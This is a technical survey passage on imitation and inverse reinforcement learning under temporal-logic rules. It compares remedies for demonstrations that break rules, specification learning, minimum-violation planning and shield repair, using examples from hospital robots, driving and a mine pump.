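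$$\operatorname{Viol}_{\varphi}(\tau)=\min_{N:\;\tau\setminus N\,\models\,\varphi}\;\sum_{t\in N}\gamma^{t}$$

N is the set of deleted steps. If the rule is "never drive on gravel" and γ = 1, the penalty is 3 for a run with three steps on gravel and 300 for a run with 300 steps on gravel.

To calculate the cost, a program lets the automaton either read each label as usual or skip it, which costs γᵗ and leaves the automaton state unchanged. Let C_t(q) be the lowest cost of being in state q before label t. Then

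$$C_{t+1}(q')=\min\Big\{C_t(q')+\gamma^{t},\;\min_{q:\,\delta(q,L(s_t))=q'}C_t(q)\Big\}$$

For a finite task, the violation cost is the lowest final value among the accepting states. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider rules that apply indefinitely, so they add the expected cost of behaving randomly after the recording ends.

Suppose the hospital robot could leave the ward and went J-W-J-H-J-W. Deleting the first ward visit would leave a compliant run, so with γ = 1 the cost is 1. The run J-W has infinite cost under the full rule, because it contains no visit to the sanitiser and deletions can't add one. If we drop the requirement to deliver and keep only the prohibition on entering the ward unsanitised, deleting W is enough and the cost is 1. Violation cost therefore works better for forbidden events than for missing required ones.

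It also measures how long a violation lasts rather than how much harm it does. Ten seconds in a forbidden room count ten times as much as one second, even if all the harm came from entering the room. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts about 37% as much as one at the start, which makes little sense for a hygiene rule.

Kasenberg and Scheutz developed the measure to infer an unknown formula from demonstrations, and one of their tests shows that a run can violate a rule through bad luck. An agent could try to reach a good state, which worked one time in a hundred, or not try. The rule was to always be in the good state. A demonstrator who tried at every step still spent nearly all of three ten-step runs in the bad state. When the researchers judged the runs by their states alone, the correct formula explained them no better than a formula that nothing can satisfy, and 18 of 20 searches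 kept only that impossible formula. When they judged the demonstrator's actions by their expected results, all 20 searches found the correct formula. An imitation learner should likewise keep a sensible action that happened to turn out badly.

### Zero likelihood

With a compliance threshold of λ = 1, the hospital robot must choose H at (J, q0) with probability p = 1. The log-likelihood used earlier, 8 ln p + 2 ln(1 − p), is minus infinity because the policy gives the two conflicting runs a probability of zero. Every policy that meets the threshold has this same log-likelihood, including one that visits the sanitiser a hundred times before each delivery, so even the eight compliant demonstrations have no influence on the choice among them.

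A threshold slightly below 1 keeps the log-likelihood finite. At λ = 0.999 the best log-likelihood is −13.8, and the learner can again distinguish a sensible policy from a wasteful one. But the designer no longer requires every run to comply. Feature matching can still fail, as it did with λ = 0.9, because no permitted policy matches how often the demonstrators sanitised first.

### Dropping, cutting and reweighting runs

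The simplest remedy is to drop both conflicting runs and clone the other eight, which gives p = 1. This assumes that the rule and the labels are right, and that a violation makes the rest of the recording unusable. The last assumption is strong for long runs. If a driver independently breaks some rule at each step with a probability of one per cent, only about five per cent of 300-step recordings contain no violation.

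Discarding the runs that break the rules also favors runs that complied by luck. With enough data, cloning only the compliant runs gives the same policy as cloning all the runs and then reweighting each action by the probability that the run goes on to comply. Both methods therefore have the same weakness when outcomes are random.

A designer can instead keep the part of each run before the violation. This assumes that the demonstrator's choices were sound until the violation and that the rule takes precedence from then on. J-W then contributes nothing to the clone, because its only action was the violation. In J-C-W, the mistake was the move into C, which a cut at the violating step would keep, so the cut belongs at the last point where compliance was possible. Cutting can also distort the results of IRL, because if the learner counted the two fragments as complete runs, the demonstrators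 would appear to make only 0.8 deliveries per run.

Reweighting keeps the conflicting runs but counts each as a fraction w of a run. The clone then chooses H with probability

$$p=\frac{8}{8+2w}$$

so a satisfaction probability of 0.9 requires w = 4/9, or about 0.444. For 0.99, w would have to be about 0.040. A fractional weight makes sense if the demonstrators might have had good reasons. But the weight comes from the target, so it is not an estimate of how often they were right.

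The designer can also change the reward or accept a trade-off between fit and compliance, as with the weight μ. The table compares the results for the hospital.

| Remedy | Probability of sanitising first | What settles the disputed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ten runs unchanged | 0.8 | The demonstrators' habits |
| Drop both conflicts | 1 | The rule, which also discredits the rest of the run |
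| Keep only the part before the violation | 1 | The rule, from that point onwards |
| Count each conflict as 0.444 of a run | 0.9 | The designer's target |
| Raise the reward for H over W by 0.811 | 0.9 | The designer's target |
| Trade-off weight μ = 10 | 0.894 | The balance between fit and compliance |

The remedy depends on the cause of the violation. An error is a reason to cut the run, and a wrong label is a reason to correct the label and replay the recording. If the demonstrator rejected the rule, someone with authority over the task has to decide whether it applies, because that can't be determined from these calculations.

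### Model, data and reward repair

Ghosh, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Model, Data and Reward Repair*, check a learned model against a formula. If the model fails, they look for the smallest change that makes it pass, first in the model or its reward, and in the data only if that doesn't work. Their formulas are mostly in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express requirements such as "the probability of eventually changing lane or slowing down is above 0.99".

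#### Changing the model

Model repair adds a matrix of changes Z to the learned transition probabilities P:

$$\min_Z\;\sum_{i,j}Z(i,j)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad M_{P+Z}\models\varphi,\quad \sum_jZ(i,j)=0\ \text{for every } i$$

The repair may not add or remove a transition, so every positive probability must stay positive. A parametric model checker turns the formula into an ordinary inequality in the unknown changes, and a numerical solver then looks for a local optimum.

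An earlier paper, *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models*, by Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues, applied this to a car approaching a slower one, using a seven-state Markov chain learned from simulated driving. In the original model, the car changed lane or slowed down with a probability above 0.99. The probability of slowing down was only about 0.18, so the model failed a requirement for it to be above 0.8. The solver met that requirement by changing two parameters by 0.36 and 0.06, which is a large repair for a method meant to make small ones. Model repair could not meet a requirement for the probability of slowing down to be below 0.1.

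In that example, the transition probabilities describe what the car's controller does, so an engineer can change them. In a Markov decision process, they usually describe the environment, such as how likely a robot is to slip on the floor, and changing them in the model doesn't change the environment.

For the hospital, we can treat the clone's choice at (J, q0) as a transition. Model repair then raises the probability of moving to H from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of moving to W from 0.2 to 0.1. It cannot reach λ = 1, because it is not allowed to remove the transition to W.

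#### Changing the data

Data repair looks for the smallest change to the dataset after which retraining gives a compliant model. If pᵢ is 1 for a data point that stays and 0 for one that the program drops, the problem is

$$\max_p\;\|p\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(p)\models\varphi$$

where M(p) is the maximum-likelihood model for the remaining data. The designer can protect reliable points by fixing their pᵢ at 1.

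If each run must be kept or dropped whole, dropping one hospital conflict gives 8/9, or 0.889, which is just short of 0.9. Both must therefore be dropped, which gives 1. If fractions are allowed, the two conflicts can together count as 0.889 of a run. The objective above favors uneven weights, so it would keep one conflict at 0.889 and drop the other. Weighting each at 0.444 would produce the same clone.

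The 2018 paper tested both repairs on a three-by-three grid of wireless nodes. A message had to cross from one corner to the other within a given expected number of forwarding attempts. The original model met a limit of 100. For a limit of 40, model repair lowered the nodes' probabilities of ignoring a message by 0.045 and 0.04. For a limit of 19, only data repair had a solution.

In the forwarding data, 40 per cent of attempts succeeded. The data repair reduced the relative weight of the failed attempts to 0.00001, so forwarding almost always succeeds in the retrained model. The repair also reduced the probability that two of the nodes ignore a message from 0.5 to about 0.05. These changes are a correction if the discarded records were corrupt. But if the records showed real radio failures, the network still fails to meet the limit, even though the repaired model meets it.

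#### Changing the reward

For reward repair, Ghosh and colleagues use a standard IRL model in which a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. Let P be the distribution of trajectories under the learned reward. They look for a distribution Q that stays close to P by Kullback-Leibler divergence and satisfies the rules as far as possible, with slack. For a single rule with importance k, the solution is

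$$Q(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P(\tau)\,e^{-k\,[1-\varphi(\tau)]}$$

where φ(τ) is 1 if the trajectory complies and 0 if it doesn't, and Z here is a number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula multiplies the probability of every violating trajectory by e^(−k) before this rescaling. As k grows, Q approaches the clone's distribution conditioned on compliance. The last step is to estimate a new reward from Q.

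That step may not work exactly, because the new reward must use the same state features as the old one. In the hospital, features of the location alone are not enough, but on the product the designer can subtract k whenever the robot enters the fail state.

Their case study of a car passing a stationary van solves a simpler problem. It shows how to correct a reward at a single state, but doesn't test reward repair on demonstrations that break the rules. The demonstration was compliant, but the best policy under the learned reward drove into the van from the cell just behind it. They required the value of changing lane in that cell to exceed the value of driving on, and looked for the smallest change in the reward weights that achieved this. The weight on distance from danger rose from 0.29 to 0.39, and the new policy changed lane. However, the original policy already changed lane in the starting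 cell, so a car that began there would never have reached the cell behind the van.

### When reweighting and reward repair differ

In the hospital, reward repair must satisfy

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2\,e^{-k}}=0.9$$

which gives e^(−k) = 0.444 and k = 0.811. This is the same factor as for reweighting the data. There is only one disputed choice, and each recording contains it once, so multiplying the two conflicting recordings by 0.444 changes the odds of that choice exactly as multiplying the probability of the violating trajectory does.

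The results can differ when the robot makes more than one choice. Suppose it can first reach J by an east or a west corridor, both permitted. In five of ten demonstrations it takes the east corridor and sanitises. In the other five it takes the west corridor and goes straight to the ward, perhaps because the night shift works on that side. A clone on the product takes each corridor half the time and then sanitises half the time, regardless of the corridor.

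To reach a satisfaction probability of 0.9, both remedies now need a factor of 1/9. Reweighting the recordings reduces the weight of every part of the five western runs, including the choice of corridor, so the clone also takes the east corridor 90 per cent of the time. Reward repair scales down the clone's violating trajectories, which are split evenly between the corridors, so the clone still takes each corridor half the time. Dropping the five western runs would make the robot avoid the west corridor altogether, although no rule forbids that route. Cutting each run off just before its violation would preserve both routes.

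Random outcomes add another difference, because reward repair, like conditioning on compliance, also changes the odds of chance events.

### Safety-aware apprenticeship learning

A learner that discards rule-breaking demonstrations has no examples of what to avoid. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) generates such examples from the learner's own policies. It builds on apprenticeship learning, a form of IRL that looks for a policy whose average feature totals are close to the demonstrator's. Its safety rule, also written in PCTL, limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps to p\*, which corresponds to a compliance threshold of 1 − p\*.

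The CEGAL algorithm starts with a policy known to be safe, such as staying in place, and then repeats the following steps.

1. It learns reward weights ω and finds the best policy for that reward.
2. A model checker calculates how likely this policy is to reach an unsafe state.
3. If the probability is at most p\*, the policy joins a list of safe candidates.
4. Otherwise, the program generates a counterexample, a set of unsafe paths whose total probability exceeds p\*, and the learner treats their features as something to avoid.

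If μ_E is the demonstrator's average feature total, μ_π and μ_π̃ those of safe candidates, and μ_cex that of a counterexample, the learner chooses ω to make the smallest value of

$$\omega^{\top}\big[\,b\,(\mu_E-\mu_\pi)+(1-b)\,(\mu_{\tilde\pi}-\mu_{\text{cex}})\,\big]$$

as large as possible. The weight b sets the balance between imitation and safety. It returns to 1, which is pure imitation, whenever the program finds a safe policy, and falls after each unsafe one.

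In the model of the environment, the final policy always meets the limit, and its features match the demonstrator's at least as closely as the starting policy's do. The second guarantee is weak because the starting policy, a robot that never moves, is easy to improve on. The limit takes priority over the demonstrations, which can only influence the choice among safe policies.

#### Experiments

In the first experiment, an agent crossed an eight-by-eight grid in which one move in five was random. The demonstrator's own policy had a 24.6 per cent chance of entering an unsafe cell, yet none of the 10,000 demonstrations did. That cannot happen by chance, so somebody must have selected the successful runs. Ordinary apprenticeship learning on these demonstrations produced a policy that entered an unsafe cell 82.6 per cent of the time. CEGAL reduced this to 19.0 per cent with a limit of 20 per cent,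 and to 4.2 per cent with a limit of 5 per cent. Zhou and Li did not test a learner on unselected demonstrations, so we can't tell how much of the 82.6 per cent came from the selection.

The other two experiments used standard simulated tasks, each with 2,000 compliant demonstrations. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps, and the rule forbids tilting the pole too far while the cart is away from the centre. In mountain car, the agent must climb out of a valley within 66 steps, and the rule limits its speed near both edges. The table lists the percentage probability of a violation, followed by the average number of steps. More steps are better for cart-pole and fewer are better for mountain car.

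| Policy | Cart-pole | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning | 49.1 / 165 | 69.2 / 54 |
| Safest policy | 0.0 / 8 | 0.0 / never arrives |
| CEGAL, limit 40% | not reported | 29.3 / 61 |
| CEGAL, limit 30% | 17.2 / 121 | 18.9 / 64 |
| CEGAL, limit 20% | 17.2 / 122 | 4.9 / never arrives |
| CEGAL, limit 10% | 7.2 / 136 | not reported |
| CEGAL, limit 5% | 0.04 / 83 | not reported |

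In cart-pole, the policy for the stricter limit of 10 per cent was safer and better at the task than the one for 30 per cent. CEGAL therefore finds an acceptable policy but not necessarily the best one. In mountain car, the demonstrators reached the top in 40 steps on average without a violation, so the failure at 20 per cent may be due to the features or the search rather than a conflict between the rule and the task. The violation probabilities for both tasks come from a model that Zhou and Li built from sampled data.

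All of these demonstrations complied with the rules, so the experiments show that CEGAL can correct a bad generalisation from good data, but not how it handles data that conflict with them. For the hospital, CEGAL would search only deterministic policies on the product. With p\* = 0.1, going straight to the ward fails the check and sanitising first passes, so the two conflicts would not affect the choice between them.

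### Recent work with imperfect data

Recorded violations can also serve as negative examples. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns from ordinary demonstrations and a set of "non-preferred" runs that contain risky behaviour. Each label applies to a whole run, so the method infers which states and actions were risky using multiple-instance learning, a technique for learning about individual items from labels on groups of them. The later *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns a cost that estimates how likely behaviour is to be non-preferred, then looks for a policy with high reward and limited cost.

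Neither method is given an explicit rule. With a specification automaton, a program could sort the runs and identify the violating step without any inference. But it would also missort runs if the rule had errors, whereas a person who marks runs as non-preferred can excuse a violation made in an emergency.

Several driving systems combine imitation with a separate signal for the rules. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) trains a planner to favour trajectories close to a human driver's and to reproduce the scores of a rule-based teacher that penalises failures such as collisions. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) gives more weight to rare events in driving logs, such as stops at traffic lights, and trains the network to represent the state of the light and the stop line. It chooses which examples to emphasise based on what the demonstrator did next. Without a separate check against the rule, this kind of weighting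 could also emphasise the demonstrator's violations.

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, report rule compliance after such training. They trained a model to imitate an automated driver in the CARLA simulator, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward was for following three rules from the UK Highway Code, minus the squared difference between the model's action and the demonstrator's. The rules are written in first-order logic and apply to a short projection of each action, so no automaton tracks the past.

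The reward trades off obeying the rules against matching the demonstrator's throttle, and the balance depends on how many rules apply. If one rule applies, obeying it is worth 2.05, more than any difference from the demonstrator's throttle can subtract. If three apply, obeying one of them is worth 0.68, so the reward is higher for keeping the demonstrator's throttle setting when compliance would require changing it by more than 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

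On about 3,600 held-out images, the best training variant raised the share of rule checks that the policy passed from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent and cut the average throttle error from 47 to 19 per cent. This suggests that the clone was probably breaking rules largely because it imitated the demonstrator badly. If most of its violations had been faithful copies of the demonstrator's, better compliance should have worsened its fit to the demonstrations.

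The exception may be icy roads, where the clone obeyed the speed rule only 43.6 per cent of the time and the final policies always did. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to demonstrations that did not always comply. But they list only clear and rainy weather among the recorded conditions, and a vision-language model labelled the road surfaces, so some of the "ice" may have been wet road. The clone also never slowed down when it had to give way to pedestrians. The description of the automated demonstrator mentions red lights and obstacles ahead, so it may have had no rule for pedestrians waiting to cross. If so, the first case is a labelling error and the second is a rule the demonstrator never followed, but the same reward treats both as violations to train away.

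### Justified exceptions

A written rule should not always override the demonstrations that break it, even though somebody is responsible for the rule and can explain it. For example, a rule may forbid a car from ever crossing a solid line (G¬c). When a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, human drivers wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic, cross the line slowly and return to their lane.

If the rule is a hard constraint, the car waits until the lorry is moved. Discarding every demonstration that breaks the rule is worse, because it deletes the only recordings that show how to pass a blocked lane safely. A threshold of λ = 0.99 would let the car cross the line on one trip in a hundred, whether its lane is blocked or clear. Fitting the demonstrations may make the car more likely to cross when its lane is blocked, but the threshold does not require this.

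The usual reply is that the exception belongs in the formula. Esterle and colleagues give a procedure for this. They split each legal rule into a premise, which determines when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which determines what the driver must do. They then add the negation of each exception to the premise. If b means that the lane is blocked and o that there is oncoming traffic, the revised rule could be

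$$G\big((\neg b\lor o)\rightarrow\neg c\big)$$

The car may now cross only if its lane is blocked and nothing is coming. If a designer replays the same recordings with the new automaton, the careful crossings are no longer conflicts, but crossings on a clear road still are.

The same revision would solve the hospital's problem if the two runs that broke the rule were emergencies. Let e mean that there is an emergency, and change the rule to (¬w U (h ∨ e)) ∧ F w. If e is true at the start of both J-W runs, and the automaton reads that first label, it moves directly to q1. The two moves to the ward then count at (J, q1), where the other eight runs also move to the ward. All ten demonstrations comply with the revised rule, and the clone satisfies it with probability 1 without discarding any data.

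This works only if the recordings include e, and the ten in the example don't. Predicates for exceptions can also be hard to define. German law allows drivers to depart from the keep-right rule when "traffic density justifies" it, but Esterle and colleagues found no density values that an automated vehicle could use, so they count nearby vehicles. The law also forbids driving so slowly as to impede traffic "without good reason", and nobody can list every good reason in advance. Even "blocked" must be defined carefully, because if it is true whenever the vehicle ahead is stationary, the revised rule lets the car cross a solid line to overtake a queue at a red light.

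The opposite risk is excusing too much. A designer who looks only at the recordings can always find an exception that covers every violation in them, even an irrelevant one such as "unless it is Tuesday". The frequency of violations is also poor evidence that they are justified. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* concludes from drivers' deviations that automated vehicles need knowledge of human behaviour as well as fixed rules to drive more flexibly. That may be reasonable for following distances in dense traffic, but common speeding does not show that the limit should have an exception. The recordings can suggest where an exception may be missing, but whoever is responsible for the rule has to decide whether to add it.

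## Rules that are incomplete or cannot all be kept

A rule set can leave out something that every demonstrator took for granted, and demonstrations can sometimes supply what is missing. They cannot make it possible to follow every rule if the rules contradict each other or if the environment prevents any policy from keeping them all.

### A missing clause

In *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, Wen and colleagues repeated their 2017 grid experiment without the clause about avoiding red cells, then judged the resulting policy by the full rule. All the demonstrations still avoided red. Overall, the policy did only slightly worse than the one trained with the full rule, but much worse from some cells close to obstacles, such as the one in row 7, column 5. This is probably because, without the clause, the satisfaction term no longer discourages the learner from moving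 into red cells.

Wen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can compensate for an incomplete rule set if the reward features can express the missing part and that part requires no extra memory. Avoiding red cells requires none, because whether a move is bad depends only on where it leads. The condition on features is easy to overlook because, without the clause, the automaton lacks the transitions that produced the feature for red cells, and the designer has to think of that feature independently.

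Missing memory is a more serious problem. Suppose the designer of the invented hospital writes only F w, "get to the ward eventually". The automaton then has one waiting state and one accepting state, so the policy's input at J is the same whether or not the robot has already sanitised. A reward can change only how often the robot chooses H there. After training on the eight compliant demonstrations, the policy satisfies the full rule with probability 0.5, the same as the plain clone. The satisfaction term does not help, because this policy already satisfies F w with probability 1.

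By contrast, the robot could learn from the existing recordings to obey an unstated ban on entering a staff kitchen next to the junction, because no demonstrator went in and staying out is right both before and after sanitising.

### Asking the demonstrator

If the missing part requires memory, a learner can try to infer the automaton itself. Memarian and colleagues did this in 2020 for the simulated aircraft described earlier, starting without any rule. Their method uses L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for building an automaton from yes-or-no answers.

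1. The learner proposes a sequence of subgoals. The demonstrator carries it out, and the environment signals whether this completes the task. If it does, the demonstrator records several demonstrations of the sequence.
2. Once it has enough answers, the learner proposes an automaton.
3. The program runs IRL on the product of the environment and this automaton, then measures how often the resulting policy completes the task.
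4. If the success rate is too low, the program simulates runs to find a sequence that the automaton misjudges, and the questions resume.

L\* determines the number of states by comparing histories. If some continuation completes the task after one history but not after another, the two histories must lead to different states. In the hospital, for example, going to W fulfils the rule after a visit to H but not at the start.

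A learner can easily miss such a difference. Suppose the hospital robot could leave the ward again. Neither stopping nor going to W fulfils the rule, whether the robot is at the start or has just made an unsanitised entry. A learner that had tried only these two continuations would treat both histories as the same state, and its automaton would let the robot make up for the violation by sanitising later. To distinguish the two histories, the learner would have to try H followed by W, which fulfils the rule from the start but not after the violation.

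The same kind of error occurred in the hardest aircraft task. An intermediate automaton accepted the correct sequence (R0, R1, R2, R3, R0), but it also accepted R0, R2, R0, R1, R2, R3, R0, in which the early visit to R2 fails the task. The method still found a correct automaton for each of the three tasks within three rounds.

Answering the questions can take effort or cause harm, because someone has to carry out the proposed sequences, including those that break the rule. In the hospital, that could mean sending an unsanitised robot into the ward. The environment must also signal success, which it can do for a hygiene rule only if something checks for compliance. The final test measures the success rate, so a policy that never leaves the correct route can pass even if its automaton misjudges detours.

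Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, instead ask a teacher to judge runs that nobody has to carry out. Their learner keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the answers so far. It compares its current hypothesis with another formula from the list, constructs a run that satisfies only one of the two, and asks the teacher whether that run is acceptable. Every answer eliminates at least one formula. If no such run exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the other formula without asking.

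In one of their examples, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The learner found this rule after 16 questions when the teacher also gave a hint in ordinary language, and after 20 without it. In tests on 36 formulas, the learner identified every one when it compared all rival formulas, asking fewer than seven questions on average in addition to using ten initial labelled runs. The teacher in these tests was a program. A person might make mistakes, and because the learner discards every formula that contradicts an answer, one mistake could permanently eliminate the correct formula.

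This kind of question would suit the two J-W recordings in the hospital. The original rule forbids the robot from going straight to the ward in an emergency, but the version with an exception for emergencies allows it. A supervisor could immediately say whether it should be allowed.

### Learning rules from recorded runs

A restraining bolt is a device that observes a reinforcement learner through its own sensors and rewards it for following a temporal-logic rule. *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) uses one to transfer a rule between agents with different actions and sensors. An expert performs a task and marks each run as good or bad. The bolt's sensors convert the runs into traces, the L\* algorithm builds an automaton from them, and the bolt rewards the new learner for reaching an accepting state.

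The expert does not know the automaton and is no longer available to answer questions, so a program answers them from the recordings. It answers "no" if a trace was recorded as bad and "yes" otherwise. It accepts any proposed automaton that classifies every recorded trace correctly.

In one test, the expert played a version of the video game Breakout in which the paddle fired bullets, and cleared the columns of bricks from left to right. The learner had to clear them in the same order by bouncing a ball. The other tests involved a robot visiting coloured cells and a Minecraft-like game in which only the expert could teleport. De Giacomo and colleagues report that the learner succeeded in all three but give no numerical results. They labelled the runs with a known formula, so the labels contained no errors of judgement.

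Answering "yes" to every unrecorded trace makes the learned rule permissive. Suppose the hospital's eight compliant runs are marked as good and the two J-W runs as bad. If L\* queries a trace in which the robot waits one step at J and then enters the ward unsanitised, the program returns "yes" because no such run is on record. It would also return "yes" for a robot that never leaves J. The bolt could then reward the robot for doing nothing, so the method needs a wide variety of bad examples.

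Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, let the learner generate the bad examples itself. Their method alternates between a program that proposes formulas and a reinforcement learner that tries to get the highest task reward while satisfying the latest formula. The score of a formula φ is

$$F(\varphi)=\frac{\text{earlier runs of the learner that violate }\varphi}{\text{all earlier runs of the learner}}\times\begin{cases}1&\text{if every demonstration satisfies }\varphi\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

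A genetic algorithm searches for a formula with a high score. It starts with simple formulas, such as "always stay more than θ away from red", then swaps and changes their parts, fits numbers such as θ, and penalises long formulas. The reinforcement learner finds a new policy under the best formula, and the next formula must also exclude that policy's runs. After four or five rounds, the program keeps the formula whose policy best matches the demonstrators' actions.

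The method therefore treats behaviour as forbidden if it earns reward and the demonstrators never do it, so it can infer a rule from a habit they all share. A single demonstration that breaks a rule gives that rule a score of zero, so the method could not learn the sanitiser rule from all ten hospital runs. It needs a task reward as well as demonstrations.

Cho and colleagues trained on 20 or 100 demonstrations per task and then moved the learned formulas to new environments. Their method broke the true rules less often than the five baselines did, but it still broke them in 63.3 per cent of runs in the peg-insertion task. They attribute this partly to the measure, which counts a run as a failure after a single bad time step, and partly to the training method, which turns the formula into a penalty that a high reward can outweigh.

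They also tested the formulas separately by looking only at runs that satisfied them. The table gives the percentage of these runs that still broke the true rule, for one example formula per task.

| Task | True rule | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3 |
| Navigation | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5 |
| Wiping | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 0 |
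| Peg insertion | Keep contact with the gripper until insertion, and with the hole once the peg has tilted far enough | 11.2 |

The comparison for peg insertion suggests that enforcement caused more of the violations than the formula did. The formula for the ordered visits, however, is incomplete. Without its numbers, it is (F blue U green) U red, which enforces the right order only if the robot starts outside red and never moves from one region to another in a single step. A run that starts in red satisfies the formula immediately, even if the robot never visits the other two regions.

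In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) extracted logical rules from human trajectories in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a traffic simulator. They then gave the rules to a reinforcement learner so that it would not break social norms while exploring.

Errors in the recordings make learning a rule even harder. For each recorded trace, the method in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* considers all traces that differ from it in at most k entries. It then tries to find a short formula that fits at least one trace in each of these groups. The method recovered parts of the true rule for five of six common rule patterns, and the paper calls these results preliminary.

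In another test, the true rule required the air conditioning to come on at the next step whenever a room was hot and occupied. In three of four cases, the method instead learned G(AC → Occ), which allows the air conditioning to be on only when the room is occupied. A controller that never turned it on would satisfy the learned rule but break the true one whenever an occupied room got hot.

### When no policy can comply

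A complete and correct rule set may still be impossible to satisfy. If the transition probabilities are known, a designer can check this before training by calculating the highest satisfaction probability that any policy could achieve. The equation is the same as for a given policy, except that it takes the best action instead of averaging over the policy's choices:

$$x^*(s,q)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\;x^*\big(s',\delta(q,L(s'))\big)$$

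As before, x\* is 1 in accepting states, and iteration starts from 0 elsewhere. If x\* at the initial state is below λ, no policy can meet the threshold. The hospital's faulty door causes a violation on 15 per cent of runs, so x\* is 0.85. The designer could lower λ to 0.85, but the robot would then have to choose H at (J, q0) every time, regardless of the demonstrations. With λ = 0.8, the robot could choose H with any probability of at least 0.941.

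Contradictory rules give x\* = 0. Suppose the sanitiser is closed for repairs and someone adds the rule "never go to H". The robot now breaks the new rule if it sanitises and the old one if it doesn't. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (Grover, Gupta and Křetínský, 2026) describes minimum-violation planning as a more realistic aim in such cases. This means finding the behaviour that breaks the rules least, according to some measure.

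The violation cost that Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced is one such measure. Here it gives a tie, because deleting one step from J-H-J-W removes the forbidden visit to the sanitiser, and deleting one step from J-W removes the unsanitised entry. In 2018 work on norm conflicts, Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore gave each norm a weight and looked for a policy that minimises the weighted sum of violation costs.

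#### Weights and strict priority

Strict priority is an alternative to weights. The planner first minimises violations of the most important rule, then uses the next rule only to choose among the policies that tie on the first. This can select a different policy than weighting would.

Suppose the main sanitiser is closed but there is another at the far end of the building. The rules are to sanitise before entering the ward and to deliver on time. If the rules are weighted, an unsanitised entry adds a penalty of 20 and each minute of delay adds a penalty of 1.

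| Choice | Unsanitised entries | Minutes late | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the ward | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Use the distant sanitiser | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The weights favour going straight to the ward. Strict priority for hygiene favours using the distant sanitiser, and would even if the delay were five hours. If the delay were only 15 minutes, both approaches would favour using the distant sanitiser.

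A large enough weight can reproduce strict priority. If delays never exceed 60 minutes and outcomes are certain, any hygiene weight above 60 is enough. But suppose a 30-minute detour reduces the probability of an unsanitised entry by only 0.001. Strict priority requires the detour, whereas a weighted planner takes it only if the hygiene weight exceeds 30,000. Because a planner with strict priority accepts any delay for the slightest improvement in hygiene, the less important rule can become almost irrelevant.

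Weights also depend on the units. Grover and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must stay at least 2,000 mm from a wall and keep the temperature at 18 degrees or above. If a program takes the worse of the two margins, a value of −20 may mean that the robot is 2 cm too close or that the room is 20 degrees too cold. Similarly, if the delivery robot's designer measures the delay in seconds without changing the weights, a 15-minute delay counts as 900 instead of 15, and the robot goes straight to the ward. Such a change does not affect strict priority.

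Demonstrations could help set the weights. If the violation costs are features of the reward, IRL can infer how much delay the demonstrators accepted to avoid an unsanitised entry. This works only if the demonstrators faced such conflicts, and the learned weights will reflect all their compromises, including bad ones.

### Repairing a specification

A designer can also change the rules so that a policy can satisfy them. Georgescu and colleagues automate this for the shield described earlier, whose GR(1) rules pair assumptions about the environment with requirements for the system.

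One example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high and must stay off after methane appears, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both requirements.

A monitor watches for violations of the assumptions. When it detects one, the program pauses normal operation and repairs the specification in the following order:

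1. It weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
2. It checks whether the system can still meet all its requirements under the new assumptions. If so, they stay as they are.
3. If not, it calculates how the environment could force a failure and uses this counterexample to weaken the requirements.
4. It builds a new shield from the repaired specification.

For the mine, the repaired rule requires the pump to run after high water, but only if there is no methane. The methane rule stays unchanged, so it effectively takes priority.

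Georgescu and colleagues tested this with a reinforcement learner that could increase its reward by choosing when to pump. With the adaptive shield, every test run satisfied the repaired requirements, with an average reward of −765. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also satisfied them every time but received only −1,018. A shield that enforced both original requirements and allowed any action when they conflicted received −747 but never passed the test.

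In the video game Seaquest, the specification assumed that a submarine's oxygen falls at a constant rate, but in the test it fell twice as fast below a certain level. This made some goals of reaching divers unachievable. The repair weakened only those goals and kept the requirement never to run out of oxygen. Every run with the adaptive shield succeeded, while every run with a shield based on the original assumption failed.

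These success rates measure compliance with the repaired requirements. Whenever high water and methane occur together, the pump breaks the original high-water rule, yet the run can still count as a success. That is reasonable if the original rules were impossible to keep, but a perfect score after a repair does not show that the pump always followed the original rules.

### Revising rules from observed behaviour

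The repair in the mine responds to a fact about the environment. Revising a rule because people break it is more controversial. The argument for doing so is that rules can be wrong, and people's behaviour may be the best available evidence of this. Baert and colleagues point out that social norms are often implicit and specific to one environment, so a designer may be unable to write them all down in advance. A robot that follows an outdated rule may behave in ways that nobody around it wants or expects.

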